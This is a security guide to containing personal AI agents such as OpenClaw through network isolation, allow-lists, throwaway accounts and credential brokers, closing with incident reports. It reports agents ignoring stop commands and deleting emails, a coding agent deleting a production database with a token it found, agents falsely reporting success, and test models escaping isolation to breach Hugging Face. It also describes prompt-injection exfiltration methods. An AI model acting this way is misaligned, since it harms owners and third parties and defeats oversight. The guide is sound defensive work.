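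This command logs in to the agent's machine and connects port 18789 on the laptop to port 18789 on the other machine's loopback address. The owner then opens `http://127.0.0.1:18789` in her browser. Anyone scanning the machine may find its SSH service but not the control panel. The SSH service should accept only key files, not passwords, because attackers try common passwords on every public server they find. The owner should close the tunnel when she has finished, because a hostile web page may also be able to use it while it is open.

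A private network is more convenient for someone who uses the panel every day. Tailscale, for example, joins a person's devices in an encrypted network without opening a public port. Its Serve feature makes the panel available on that network while the gateway stays on loopback. According to OpenClaw, Tailscale's proof of identity covers only the panel's own connection, so other ways into the gateway still need a token or password. Owners should also be careful not to confuse Serve with Funnel, a Tailscale feature that publishes a service to the whole internet.

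The gateway can also listen directly on the home network or the private network, with a login and a firewall that admits only known devices. This is weaker, because malicious software on any permitted device can try to log in. OpenClaw's own advice is to prefer Tailscale Serve to listening on the local network.

### Keeping the agent away from its neighbours

A dedicated computer protects the owner's disk, but it is still on her home network. From there it can usually connect to the router's settings page, the printer, a storage device with family files and any folders that other computers share. Household devices often accept requests from anything on the same network, and some have no password. A virtual machine on her laptop or a container with ordinary network access can normally reach the same devices.

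OpenClaw has a guard that stops its web tools from requesting pages at internal addresses. Suwansathit and colleagues found seven advisories about ways around such guards, some of which involved only writing an internal address in an unusual form. Repairing the guard isn't enough, because it covers only requests that OpenClaw makes itself, and a command that the agent runs in a shell can open its own connections. The owner therefore needs a rule that applies to the whole machine, preferably on a router or provider's firewall that the agent can't change.

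At home, the easiest way to limit the agent's network access is to put its computer on the router's guest network. Most routers let guests reach the internet but not the main network. Settings differ, so the owner should test the separation by trying to open the printer's and router's settings pages from the agent's computer. If either page loads, the separation isn't working.

Joining that computer to a private network can undo the separation. Tailscale's default policy lets every device connect to every other, so an agent on the guest network could still reach the owner's laptop over Tailscale. The owner needs a policy that lets the laptop connect to the agent's computer but not the reverse.

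On a cloud instance, an agent can often reach a credential service run by the provider, usually at 169.254.169.254, that answers requests only from that instance. If the owner has given the instance permission to use other parts of her cloud account, a program on it can request temporary credentials from this service. An agent on an otherwise empty server might then be able to read her stored backups or start expensive machines. Some of the disguised addresses that got past OpenClaw's guard were in the same 169.254 range.

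The best protection is to give the instance no permissions in the cloud account, because then the service has no valuable credentials to hand out. The owner can also block the agent's user account from connecting to port 80 at that address. Blocking every port could break domain name lookups on Google's cloud, which uses the same address for them. Amazon's newer version of the service requires an extra step before it provides credentials. This makes a simple web-fetching tool harder to misuse, but a program running on the server can also complete that step.

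Other servers in the same cloud account and other containers may also accept connections from the agent. OpenClaw warns that if a gateway listens on 0.0.0.0 inside a container, other containers on the same container network can reach it even when the owner hasn't published a port. The remote viewer for OpenClaw's optional sandboxed browser once had no password, so anyone who could reach it over the network could see and control the browser. The viewer now has a password by default, and the browser runs on its own container network.

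### How an outbound allow-list works

An outbound allow-list lets the agent connect only to destinations the owner has named. A simple firewall can enforce the list by IP address, but large services use many addresses and change them often, so an agent limited to today's addresses may stop working next week. The agent may also be able to reach unrelated sites, because many sites share an address.

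A proxy can check domain names instead. The firewall lets the agent's account connect only to the proxy. To send a Telegram message, the agent's software requests a connection to `api.telegram.org` on port 443 from the proxy. The proxy checks that the name is on its list of allowed names, looks up the address and opens the connection. It rejects requests for names that aren't on the list, such as `unknown.example`. Because the proxy looks up the names, the owner can block the agent's own DNS queries, which an attacker could otherwise use to send out data.

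The firewall rule is as important as the proxy. Many programs use a proxy only if they are configured to, and a malicious program can ignore that configuration. If the agent's account can still open direct connections, the allow-list only restricts software that uses the proxy. If the agent's machine enforces the rules itself, the agent also mustn't have administrator rights on it, because it could then switch the rules off.

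An allow-list would have stopped only part of an attack that Suwansathit and colleagues describe. A malicious skill on ClawHub claimed to provide financial data and told users to install an extra program first. The Mac instructions led to a code-sharing page and then to a script at a bare IP address. An allow-list on the agent's machine would have blocked both. The Windows version came from GitHub, which many owners would permit because their agents work with code. The skill also relied on people to carry out its instructions, and if an owner did so on her everyday laptop, rules on the agent's machine would not have protected her.

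An agent can also leak data through permitted services. It connects to `api.telegram.org` whether it is writing to its owner or to an attacker's account, so a proxy that checks only the domain name can't distinguish the two. The same is true of a mail provider, or of a site where anyone can create a folder and upload files. If the model provider stores files for its customers, hostile text could give the agent an attacker's API key and tell it to upload documents with that key, which would send them to the attacker's account over an approved connection.

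A proxy like Docker's could prevent that last trick if it always replaced the key in the request with the owner's. For other services, the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and check which account or recipient the agent was using. That is difficult to set up, and it gives the proxy access to all the agent's messages. Most owners will benefit more from a shorter list and from limits on the accounts.

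An agent that browses freely can't be limited to a short list of sites, because nobody knows in advance which pages it will need. Letting it read pages but not submit forms doesn't prevent leaks, because the address of a page it requests can contain private data. One answer is to split the work between two agents, one that browses but has no private files and one that has the files but can't browse. The owner then has to watch what passes between them, because text from a hostile page can still reach the second agent through the first one's summary.

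### One agent at home and in the cloud

Suppose an owner wants an agent to collect her invoices. It receives photographs over Telegram, reads a mailbox she created for it, and uses a model from a cloud provider. It doesn't need to browse the web. She is choosing between a spare computer at home and a small cloud instance, both running Linux.

On the spare computer, she erases the disk, creates an ordinary user account for the agent and joins the computer to the guest network. The gateway listens on loopback. She forwards no ports on the router and turns off the feature that lets programs open ports automatically. Telegram still works because the gateway opens that connection itself. The guest network also blocks connections from her laptop, so she reaches the panel over a private network whose policy allows connections only from the laptop to the spare computer.

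On the cloud instance, she also leaves the gateway on loopback, but there is no household router in front of it, so she uses the provider's firewall to block every incoming connection except SSH from her home IP address. If that address changes often, she can connect over a private network and block SSH from the internet too. She gives the instance no permissions in her cloud account and keeps it on a separate network from any other servers she rents.

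| Direction | Spare computer at home | Cloud instance |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound | No forwarded ports; panel over a one-way private network | Provider's firewall blocks everything except SSH from her address; panel over an SSH tunnel |
| Sideways | Guest network; no connections to the laptop, router page, printer or storage | No connections to the credential service or her other servers |
| Outbound | Proxy permits the model provider, Telegram, the mail provider and software updates | The same list |

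The private network at home also needs to reach its provider's servers. She allows this for the private network's process but not for the agent. Software updates can run under a separate administrator account, so the agent needs only the first three destinations. On both machines, the rules have to cover both IPv4 and IPv6, or the agent may be able to connect over the one she left out.

A mistake has different consequences on each machine. A wrong guest-network setting at home may let a hijacked agent attack the family's other devices, but strangers still can't load the panel. A wrong firewall setting in the cloud can make any service that listens beyond loopback public within minutes, but her other devices aren't on that network. If she has shared folders and old devices at home and isn't confident about the router, the cloud instance is probably safer. If she has never managed a server,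 her mistakes would do less harm on the spare computer.

She can test most of these rules in a few minutes. She tries to open the panel at the machine's public address from a phone with Wi-Fi turned off. From the agent's account, she tries to reach a website that isn't on the list, first through the proxy and then directly. She also tries the printer at home, or the credential service in the cloud. These attempts should all fail, but a message to the agent over Telegram should still get an answer.

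## Throwaway accounts and separated data

The invoice agent read a mailbox that its owner had created for it. If she had connected her everyday mailbox instead, the separate machine would have done little to protect it, because her mailbox, online drive and password manager are on other companies' servers.

The agent that Zhao and colleagues tested on a rented server could start its mail and wallet skills from the command line, so an attacker who got it to run commands could also get into its mail and wallet.

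An online drive can expose the computer that the separate machine was supposed to protect. If the owner's laptop synchronises with the drive, any file the agent deletes from the drive also disappears from the laptop, and any file an attacker plants on the drive is copied to the laptop.

A password manager is the worst thing to connect to an agent, because it contains the logins to everything else. McKerchar, head of security at the security company Sophos, points out in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that OpenClaw has a skill for the password manager 1Password. McKerchar warns that an attack could be as simple as an email asking the agent to reply with the password manager's contents. A second login step doesn't help, because the owner has already completed it for the agent.

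### New accounts for mail, messaging and code

A throwaway account is one the owner creates only for the agent, keeps free of anything valuable and can delete at any time. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* recommends a separate email address, GitHub account and phone number for most setups. If something goes wrong, the owner can cut off the agent's access without affecting her own accounts.

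An agent with its own mailbox can read only the messages sent to that address. A separate phone number keeps it out of the owner's existing WhatsApp chats, which it would have access to if it were linked to her number. If she gives the agent a separate GitHub account and invites that account to a single code repository, the agent can't change her other projects. The account also puts the agent's name on its changes, so she can tell them from her own.

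Account recovery can undo this separation. Suppose the owner lists the agent's address as the backup for her main mailbox. An attacker who controls the agent can then request a password reset for the main mailbox and read the reset link. Listing her main address as the backup for the agent's mailbox is much safer.

A new account also accumulates other people's correspondence. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, each with its own mail account, and had twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. One researcher, who had no authority over the agent he contacted, invented an urgent problem and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine messages. Another agent refused to arrange a meeting with its owner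 but gave away the owner's private email address. A separate account doesn't prevent that kind of leak, because the agent already knew the address.

The study had not yet passed peer review when Gulf News covered it in *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats*. The study also looked for single examples of failure, so it can't show how often failures happen.

Creating throwaway accounts takes work. Shapira and colleagues report that the agents in their study were supposed to set up their own email but needed a lot of human help. An owner who has spent an evening on sign-up forms and confirmation codes may well give up and connect her existing account.

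### Narrow permissions

When an owner connects an account through the provider's permission page, the provider issues a token with a list of scopes, which define what the token's holder may do. One scope might allow reading calendar entries and another changing them. The provider enforces the scopes on its own servers, so if an agent with a read-only token follows hostile text and tries to delete next week's appointments, the provider refuses the request.

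Not every connection offers this choice. The mail skill in the test by Zhao and colleagues used IMAP and SMTP, the older standards for reading and sending mail, and a password for these usually gives access to the whole mailbox. An owner who wants a read-only assistant has to connect it some other way.

Scopes can also be too broad. For messages in the owner's name, OpenClaw advises letting the agent write drafts that she approves before sending. But Gmail has a single scope for managing drafts and sending mail, so a token that can save a draft can also send it. Only the agent software enforces her approval, so an attacker who copies the token can send mail without it. She could instead give the agent a read-only token, have the agent send her the proposed text over Telegram, and paste the text into a reply herself.

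Read-only access to a main mailbox is still dangerous because password-reset links and login codes arrive there. An attacker can request a reset at a shop or social network, use the emailed link, and take over that account without changing anything in the mailbox.

Permissions also tend to accumulate, because the owner adds a scope for one job and forgets to remove it. Microsoft calls this "consent drift" and recommends that companies monitor it. Auth0, which sells login services, suggests periodically resetting an agent's permissions to the minimum. This works because the owner notices a missing permission when a job fails, but may never notice one that the agent no longer needs.

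### Tokens that expire and bills that stop

A token that expires after an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that works for years. Malware that steals passwords has begun to take agents' logins too. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* describes a case, documented by the security company Hudson Rock, in which malware copied a complete OpenClaw configuration file. If the tokens in such a file all expired within an hour, most would probably be useless by the time anyone tried them.

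Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* (2026) recommends granting an agent access only while it performs a task. An agent that prepares a tax summary in April would have no access to the bank statements in May.

A token's expiry gives little protection if the thief also gets the refresh token, which OpenClaw stores with the other tokens. An owner who sees "expires in one hour" on a permission page may therefore be less protected than they expect. An hour is also long enough to copy a mailbox. If the token allows changes to settings, an attacker can use that hour to create a rule that forwards all future mail to an outside address, and the rule will keep working after the token expires.

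Spending caps limit how much a misconfigured agent can run up in model fees. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day, to check whether anything needs attention. If each check costs 50 cents in model fees (an invented price), the daily bill is $24. If a wrong setting wakes the agent every minute, the daily bill is $720. With a cap of $30 a day, the provider would cut the agent off after 60 checks.

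TechRadar recommends setting the spending cap with the model provider as well as in OpenClaw, since the provider's cap is more reliable. An agent that can edit its own configuration could also remove a limit stored there. *OpenClaw Security Hardening*, a guide by the OpenClaw user digitalknk, suggests starting with a low daily or monthly limit for keys used unattended and setting alerts at 50, 80 and 100 per cent. An alert alone doesn't stop the spending, and the owner may be asleep when it arrives. The guide also warns that on some Claude plans, use beyond the included credit can draw on credit the owner has bought, if she has allowed this.

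A spending cap does not stop data theft, because forwarding a thousand emails costs very little. It also lets an attacker easily disable the agent by using up the budget.

### Made-up and copied data

The owner can also fill the accounts with made-up data, since nobody is harmed if a stranger reads an invented bank statement. Researchers test agents this way. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against OpenClaw and similar agents, describes a benchmark called ClawsBench that uses five mock applications to measure how many tasks an agent completes and how often it does something unsafe.

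Shapira and colleagues put an invented man's personal details, including a Social Security number, a bank account and medical information, in one agent's mailbox. The agent refused when a stranger asked directly for the Social Security number, but sent the whole email unredacted when the stranger asked for that instead. If the mailbox had belonged to a real person, the experiment would have caused a data breach.

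Giving the agent a copy is a compromise for jobs that need real content. If the agent ruins a copy of the household accounts, the original is unharmed. But a stolen copy reveals as much as the original would, so the owner should copy only what the job needs and remove details such as account numbers first.

The owner may tire of making copies and share the original folder instead. Access to a shared folder normally covers everything added later. An "Invoices" folder that held only harmless files in March might contain a scanned passport by June, because a hotel asked for one and the owner saved it next to the bill.

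An agent that behaves well on a small test account may not do so on real data. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost emails in the way Ying and colleagues describe, when OpenClaw compressed a long conversation and dropped her instruction to wait for approval. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the same instruction had worked for weeks on a much smaller inbox, which she called her "toy inbox". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that she lost hundreds of emails. A made-up mailbox could have revealed the fault beforehand, but only if it had been about as large as her real one.

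A test account can also slowly become a real one. The owner gives its email address to a courier because the agent is good at tracking parcels, and then to her dentist. A year later the account contains her appointments and receipts, but the agent still has the generous permissions she granted when it was empty. If she would lose something by deleting the account today, it is no longer a throwaway and needs the stricter permissions of a real account.

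### A broker that holds the keys

Even a throwaway account has a password or token, and an agent with access to it can leak it. *Case Study* (2026), a guide to OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore advises owners not to show the agent any credentials, including those created only for it. A broker, a separate program that the agent can't change, holds them instead.

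To search its mailbox, for example, the agent writes an ordinary request with a placeholder, such as `MAIL_KEY`, where the token belongs. The request goes to the broker, which checks that the destination is the mail provider, fetches the real token from an encrypted store, and substitutes it for the placeholder. The provider's response then goes back to the agent. Docker Sandboxes protects only the model provider's key this way, but IMDA recommends the method for credentials in general, with short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens.

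Tests of OpenClaw and five variants show why an owner shouldn't rely on the agent to keep a secret. According to *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, attempts to obtain credentials never succeeded against OpenClaw, but they succeeded 7 per cent of the time against MaxClaw and 86 per cent against QClaw. OpenClaw's result offers only limited reassurance, because the percentages are consistent with about 14 attempts per product, and Cruz got an API key from an OpenClaw installation through its chat window.

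Palo Alto Networks recommends that the owner inject keys into the agent's environment when it starts. This keeps the keys out of plaintext files, but it is weaker than using a broker, which keeps them out of the environment as well. Any command the agent runs in that environment may be able to print the injected keys.

As with Docker's proxy, an attacker who controls the agent can still use the account through the broker while the agent is running. But a broker can also restrict which requests it accepts. If it accepts only "list this week's receipts" and "fetch one receipt", a hijacked agent can't search for password resets, even though the token would allow it.

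A broker can leak the real token if the agent can edit its list of approved destinations, because the agent can add an attacker's server and have the broker send the token there. Some services also display an account's keys on a settings page, so an agent allowed to read that page gets the key in the reply. A broker that fills in placeholders in web requests can't hide the WhatsApp login, because the gateway itself needs that login to keep its connection open.

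### One mail assistant, three mailboxes

All the numbers in this example are invented. An owner has 40,000 messages in her main mailbox, from 900 people and companies, and 70 of her online accounts send password resets there. She wants an assistant to help with her mail. The assistant runs on a separate machine, and its model key has a spending limit of $20 a month.

In the first arrangement, she connects the assistant to her main mailbox with permission to read, send and delete. In the second, a rule in the main mailbox forwards order confirmations from 25 shops to a new mailbox, which soon holds 600 messages. The assistant can only read that new mailbox. In the third, she creates a throwaway mailbox with 500 made-up messages and lets the assistant do anything in it. An attacker then takes full control of the assistant, including all its tools and tokens.

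| | Full mailbox | Read-only forwarded subset | Throwaway mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the attacker can read | 40,000 | 600 | 500, all made up |
| Messages the attacker can delete | 40,000 | None | 500, all made up |
| Mail the attacker can send | As the owner, to all 900 contacts | None | From an address that nobody knows |
| Accounts at risk through password resets | Up to 70 | None, if the rule works | None |
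| Largest model bill | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Tasks the assistant can still do | Answer, sort, search and delete any mail | Add up spending, track parcels, warn of return deadlines | Practise sorting and drafting; handle new business that starts at this address |

The second arrangement reduces the number of readable messages by 98.5 per cent and still leaves the assistant with useful work. But the remaining 600 messages are sensitive because they contain her home address and everything she has bought, perhaps including medicines. New ones keep arriving until she turns off the rule.

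This protection depends on the forwarding rule. If it forwards any message from the shops that contains the word "order", it will also forward one that begins "In order to reset your password". A rule that checks only the sender can also forward resets. If 10 of the 25 shops send receipts and password resets from the same address, the attacker can request a reset at each of them, read the link in the forwarded copy, and take over 10 accounts. The owner can check for this by requesting a reset at each shop and seeing whether it reaches the assistant's mailbox. IMDA recommends this kind of test, in which someone deliberately tries an action that should fail.

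She loses almost nothing if the throwaway mailbox is compromised, but the attacker could send spam from it, and the provider might then close it. The assistant also can't help with any of the 40,000 real messages.

### Advice on whether to use such agents

Official and expert advice largely agrees on accounts and data. IMDA repeats Microsoft's advice on dedicated accounts and data almost word for word and lists Microsoft's post among its references, so the two shouldn't count as independent opinions. Forrester, a research firm that advises companies, also recommends using restricted bot accounts instead of full user accounts and keeping agents away from a company's most valuable data.

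Microsoft and McKerchar disagree about whether people should be running these agents at all. Microsoft suggests that most organisations may be right not to deploy OpenClaw. McKerchar considers it an interesting research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data, and expects even experienced companies to struggle to make it safe and still get any productive work out of it. But McKerchar also warns companies against banning it without offering an approved alternative, because staff tend to ignore such a policy.

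The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, issued a warning on 12 February 2026, but accounts of its scope differ. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* describes a formal warning against using OpenClaw and similar agents. TechRadar reports narrower advice, that organisations shouldn't deploy them on systems with sensitive or regulated data. A document from the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, cites the warning by its title, which refers to major security risks and fits either account. According to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*, the head of the British authority was less alarmed and regarded such agents as a concern for the future.

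IMDA is the most favourable of the four. It states that "the aim is not to avoid them" but to use them with clear limits. This may partly be because IMDA published in May, after OpenClaw had released more than 100 updates, whereas Microsoft and the AP published in February, within weeks of its sudden growth. IMDA still counted over 400 known vulnerabilities, and it tells individuals to keep OpenClaw away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data. An owner who followed all of IMDA's advice would have an agent that Microsoft and Sophos could probably accept as an experiment.

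People still disagree about who can be trusted to set the limits. Trend Micro, another security company, considers OpenClaw unsuitable for casual use but usable by people who know how to deploy it safely. That seems right for an agent with access to real accounts, but a beginner with a throwaway mailbox and a $20 cap can make many mistakes without losing much.

### What an agent without real data is good for

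One objection to this separation is that it removes the reason for having an agent. People want help with their real mail, and an agent can't get them a refund if its mailbox holds only made-up messages. freeCodeCamp complains that ordinary assistants can't check a phone bill or dispute an insurance decision because they can't access the accounts involved. It cites a developer, AJ Stuyvenberg, whose agent emailed back and forth with car dealers for several days and got $4,200 off the price.

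Some of the benefit of giving an agent broad access is also impossible to plan for. An agent that reads everything might notice that its owner has booked a flight for August and that her passport expires in July. She would never have thought to share those two messages for that purpose. Selecting, copying and cleaning every document herself may also take her more time than the agent saves.

Those who recommend separation concede much of this. IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs autonomy and broad access to data to be helpful, and calls the choice an inherent trade-off between safety and helpfulness. In its warning about OpenClaw, Palo Alto Networks grants that the software can feel "transformative" for an individual and needs passwords, browser cookies and files to work as designed.

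The usual reply is that owners can begin with the smallest access that still works and widen it as they gain confidence, as OpenClaw advises. Many impressive jobs need less access than they seem to. Negotiating with car dealers takes a mailbox, a description of the car and a maximum price. The dealers don't know the buyer, so a new email address would work as well as her main one. An insurance dispute needs the policy and the letters about one claim, which can be copied into a separate folder. The owner in the mailbox example could begin with made-up messages, add shop receipts a month later, and then forward her landlord's letters while she negotiates a new lease.

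Each step in widening an agent's access looks reasonable, and few owners ever take one back. After ten steps the agent may have most of the mailbox again. An end date for every addition would help, so that the agent stops receiving the landlord's letters once the lease is signed. But this doesn't help with the passport and the flight. An owner who wants an agent to notice things she hasn't thought of has to let it read widely, and she can then only limit what it can do and whom it can contact.

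The evidence on either side is thin. The case for broad access rests on individual successes like the car purchase, and people are less likely to publish the weeks in which an agent achieved nothing. TechRadar describes one success that also shows the risk, in which an agent sent a legal rebuttal to its owner's insurance company without being asked. The letter happened to work in his favour, but the agent could just as easily have sent a badly argued one.

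Nobody appears to have tested gradually widening an agent's access either. Yue started with a small inbox and still lost emails, but she moved to her full inbox in a single step and relied on an instruction when she could have restricted the agent's permissions. Studies of other restrictions suggest that an agent loses less usefulness when the restriction fits the job well. Zhao and colleagues' rules for individual tool calls barely interrupted ordinary work, whereas the approval requirement that Wang and colleagues tested blocked most legitimate changes to the agent's memory.

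A benchmark like ClawsBench could settle some of this by giving the same agent the same jobs with full, partial and minimal access, and counting completed tasks and harmful actions. In the meantime, an owner can start her agent with very little access and record which jobs fail for lack of it. After a month she will know which permissions are worth adding, and there will probably be fewer of them than the software requested at installation.

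## What containment failures look like in practice

Most of the dangers described so far come from researchers' tests, or from flaws that researchers reported without signs that attackers had used them. Accounts of boundaries that failed in real use are rarer, and they often mix up attacks, accidents and demonstrations. In an attack, someone tries to do harm through the agent. In an accident, the agent damages something its owner let it reach, without anyone intending harm. In a demonstration, researchers break their own agent on purpose, which is good evidence that a failure can happen but poor evidence of how often it does.

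### Outsiders who got in

*Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026), a post for the security company Flare, claims that exploitation began within 72 hours of "widespread adoption", which it dates only to late January. The post reports stolen API keys, intercepted messages and password-stealing malware, but it names no victims and includes no logs from a compromised machine.

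The timing is still plausible. Cheek dates the first detection of ClawHavoc, a campaign of malicious skills, to 29 January, and the number of exposed instances had begun to multiply only a day or two earlier. But owners install skills themselves, so ClawHavoc isn't evidence that strangers were getting in through open panels. Cheek's evidence about the panels comes from other researchers' reports of exploit attempts against honeypots, which don't show that anyone broke into a real instance. McKerchar made a weaker claim that month, that attackers were discussing how to use skills to build networks of hijacked computers.

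Some details in Cheek's post are wrong or misleading. It labels ClawHavoc CVE-2026-25253, but that number belongs to the stolen-token flaw in the control panel. Its figure of 312,000 instances comes from a search for machines with port 18789 open, regardless of which program was using the port. That figure is about ten times the post's figure for exposed instances.

In *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor*, a post for the security company Cato Networks, Simonovich (2026) lists more than 30,000 instances as "actively compromised" and credits Bitsight. But in Bitsight's report, Cruz counted instances that Bitsight's scanner had observed, not ones that attackers had taken over.

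Simonovich mainly describes an offer posted on 22 February on BreachForums, a forum where criminals trade stolen data. The seller wanted $25,000 in cryptocurrency for full administrative access to the computer of a chief executive in Britain, whose automation company has 11 to 50 employees. The offer included the company's database and website. It also included the executive's OpenClaw assistant, with all its conversations, the login for its control panel, a Telegram bot token and keys for the trading platform Trading 212. The executive had told the assistant about his wife, children and hobbies.

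Simonovich doesn't explain how the seller got in and doesn't report testing the access or contacting the company. The seller had joined the forum that month and had no reputation there, so the offer may be exaggerated or invented. Even if it is genuine, the intruder could have broken into the computer by a route other than OpenClaw and then found the assistant on it. The seller claimed that the executive was chatting with the assistant at that moment, so the executive apparently hadn't noticed anything.

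The assistant ran on the executive's own computer, with no boundary between them. A separate machine would have helped however the intruder got in. If the intruder came through OpenClaw, the company's files would have been on another computer. If the intruder came through the executive's computer, most of the agent's tokens and conversations would have been elsewhere. But whichever machine an agent runs on, someone who takes it over can get what its owner has told it, so the personal details the executive typed into the chat were as exposed as the API keys.

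### Agents that misused the access they had

In February, OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails while running on a Mac mini. The supposed boundary was her instruction to confirm before acting. She noticed the deletions as they happened, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*, the agent kept going despite repeated commands to stop, and she had to end it on the Mac mini itself. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as writing that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

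Windows Central also puts the loss at hundreds of emails, so retellings in which she lost the entire inbox are probably exaggerated.

The Mac mini did not protect the mailbox, and it made the agent harder to stop because the computer was in another room or at least out of reach. A stop command sent as a chat message works only if the agent software acts on it. Yue could perhaps have used her phone to revoke the agent's access on her mail provider's security page, which works no matter what the agent is doing. An owner should find and try that page before connecting the account.

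A coding agent caused a more expensive accident on Friday 24 April. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how Cursor, a programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of Crane's company, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings.

The agent was supposed to be confined to a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a login there failed, the agent tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete live data. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the database and the backups stored in the same volume.

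Crane contacted Railway's executives within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings, and PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had restored the deleted data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which describes months of data as wiped out, is therefore out of date. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway kept separate off-site backups for disasters.

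Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the sign-up steps didn't make this obvious. A token limited to the staging environment should not have worked on live data. But Crane needed a token for live web addresses, and the limits Abdelwahab describes only restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for the live project could presumably still have deleted the live database.

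Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, and the customer can cancel it during that time. The delay protects the data even if the token allows too much, and owners can look for the same feature when choosing a mail or storage provider.

PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against taking destructive actions without being asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane presents this as a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an accusing question. Railway's record of the request is much better evidence of what happened.

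A separate machine wouldn't have prevented this if somebody had copied the project folder onto it with the token still inside. This agent searched the files it could read for keys and tokens, and an owner can search every file an agent will be able to read in the same way before starting it.

### Agents of Chaos: two weeks of deliberate attacks

The *Agents of Chaos* study tested the recommended setup of separate machines and separate accounts. Shapira and colleagues also connected their six OpenClaw agents to Discord, where the agents talked to their owners, the researchers and one another. Four agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command and edit their own instructions, and some had administrator rights.

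The twenty researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes eleven cases in detail. The damage came through the agents' accounts and memory, and through their tendency to follow orders from people who weren't their owners. None of the eleven cases was an escape from a virtual machine.

In one case, a researcher changed the display name on a Discord account to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, then deleted its memory and instruction files and reassigned administrative access. A check of the permanent ID outside the model would have rejected the account in both channels.

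Several agents reported success when the job had failed. A researcher asked one of them to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages, so it reset its own mail setup and said the secret was gone. Its owner found that the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and had to reinstall the mail program by hand.

Other failures used up resources without drawing attention. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. That many tokens cost little, but larger messages or more agents could make such an exchange expensive. In an earlier test, a researcher asked one of the same two agents to watch a file, and it started two background scripts that would run indefinitely, then reported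 that the setup was complete. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each disabled an agent's mail server, and the agent never warned its owner.

Some attacks failed completely. One agent refused instructions that a researcher had hidden in encoded text, an image and fake system settings, and kept refusing through more than 14 variations. Ordinary-sounding requests from a stranger often worked better than these technical tricks.

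The study can't give a failure rate, partly because the researchers didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. They also set no limits on the agents' tools, so a careful owner's agent should be harder to misuse. But they were right to use separate machines and accounts, which kept the damage away from their personal computers.

### An isolated test environment that reached the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around this isolation. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that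 the models also got into other companies' environments.

Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but for Hugging Face the incident was like any other attack. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to METR, one of two research groups that OpenAI asked to review the events. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another.

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it disclosed this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company learned of its responsibility when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

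CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. This rests on OpenAI's own account, because the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI describes the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers didn't want. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on the missed warnings. That emphasis is more useful to people running agents, because they can't retrain the model but can decide in advance what counts as a warning and how to respond. Personal agents are unlikely to attempt anything this elaborate, since the tests called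 for hacking and used models with reduced safeguards.

### How long each failure took to notice

| Case | Kind of event | Supposed boundary | What the agent or intruder reached | How somebody noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British executive's computer | Reported attack, unconfirmed | None | Reportedly the computer, company database and agent's keys | A researcher saw the seller's offer | Unknown |
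| Yue's mailbox | Accident | An instruction to ask first | Hundreds of emails | She watched it happen | Almost none |
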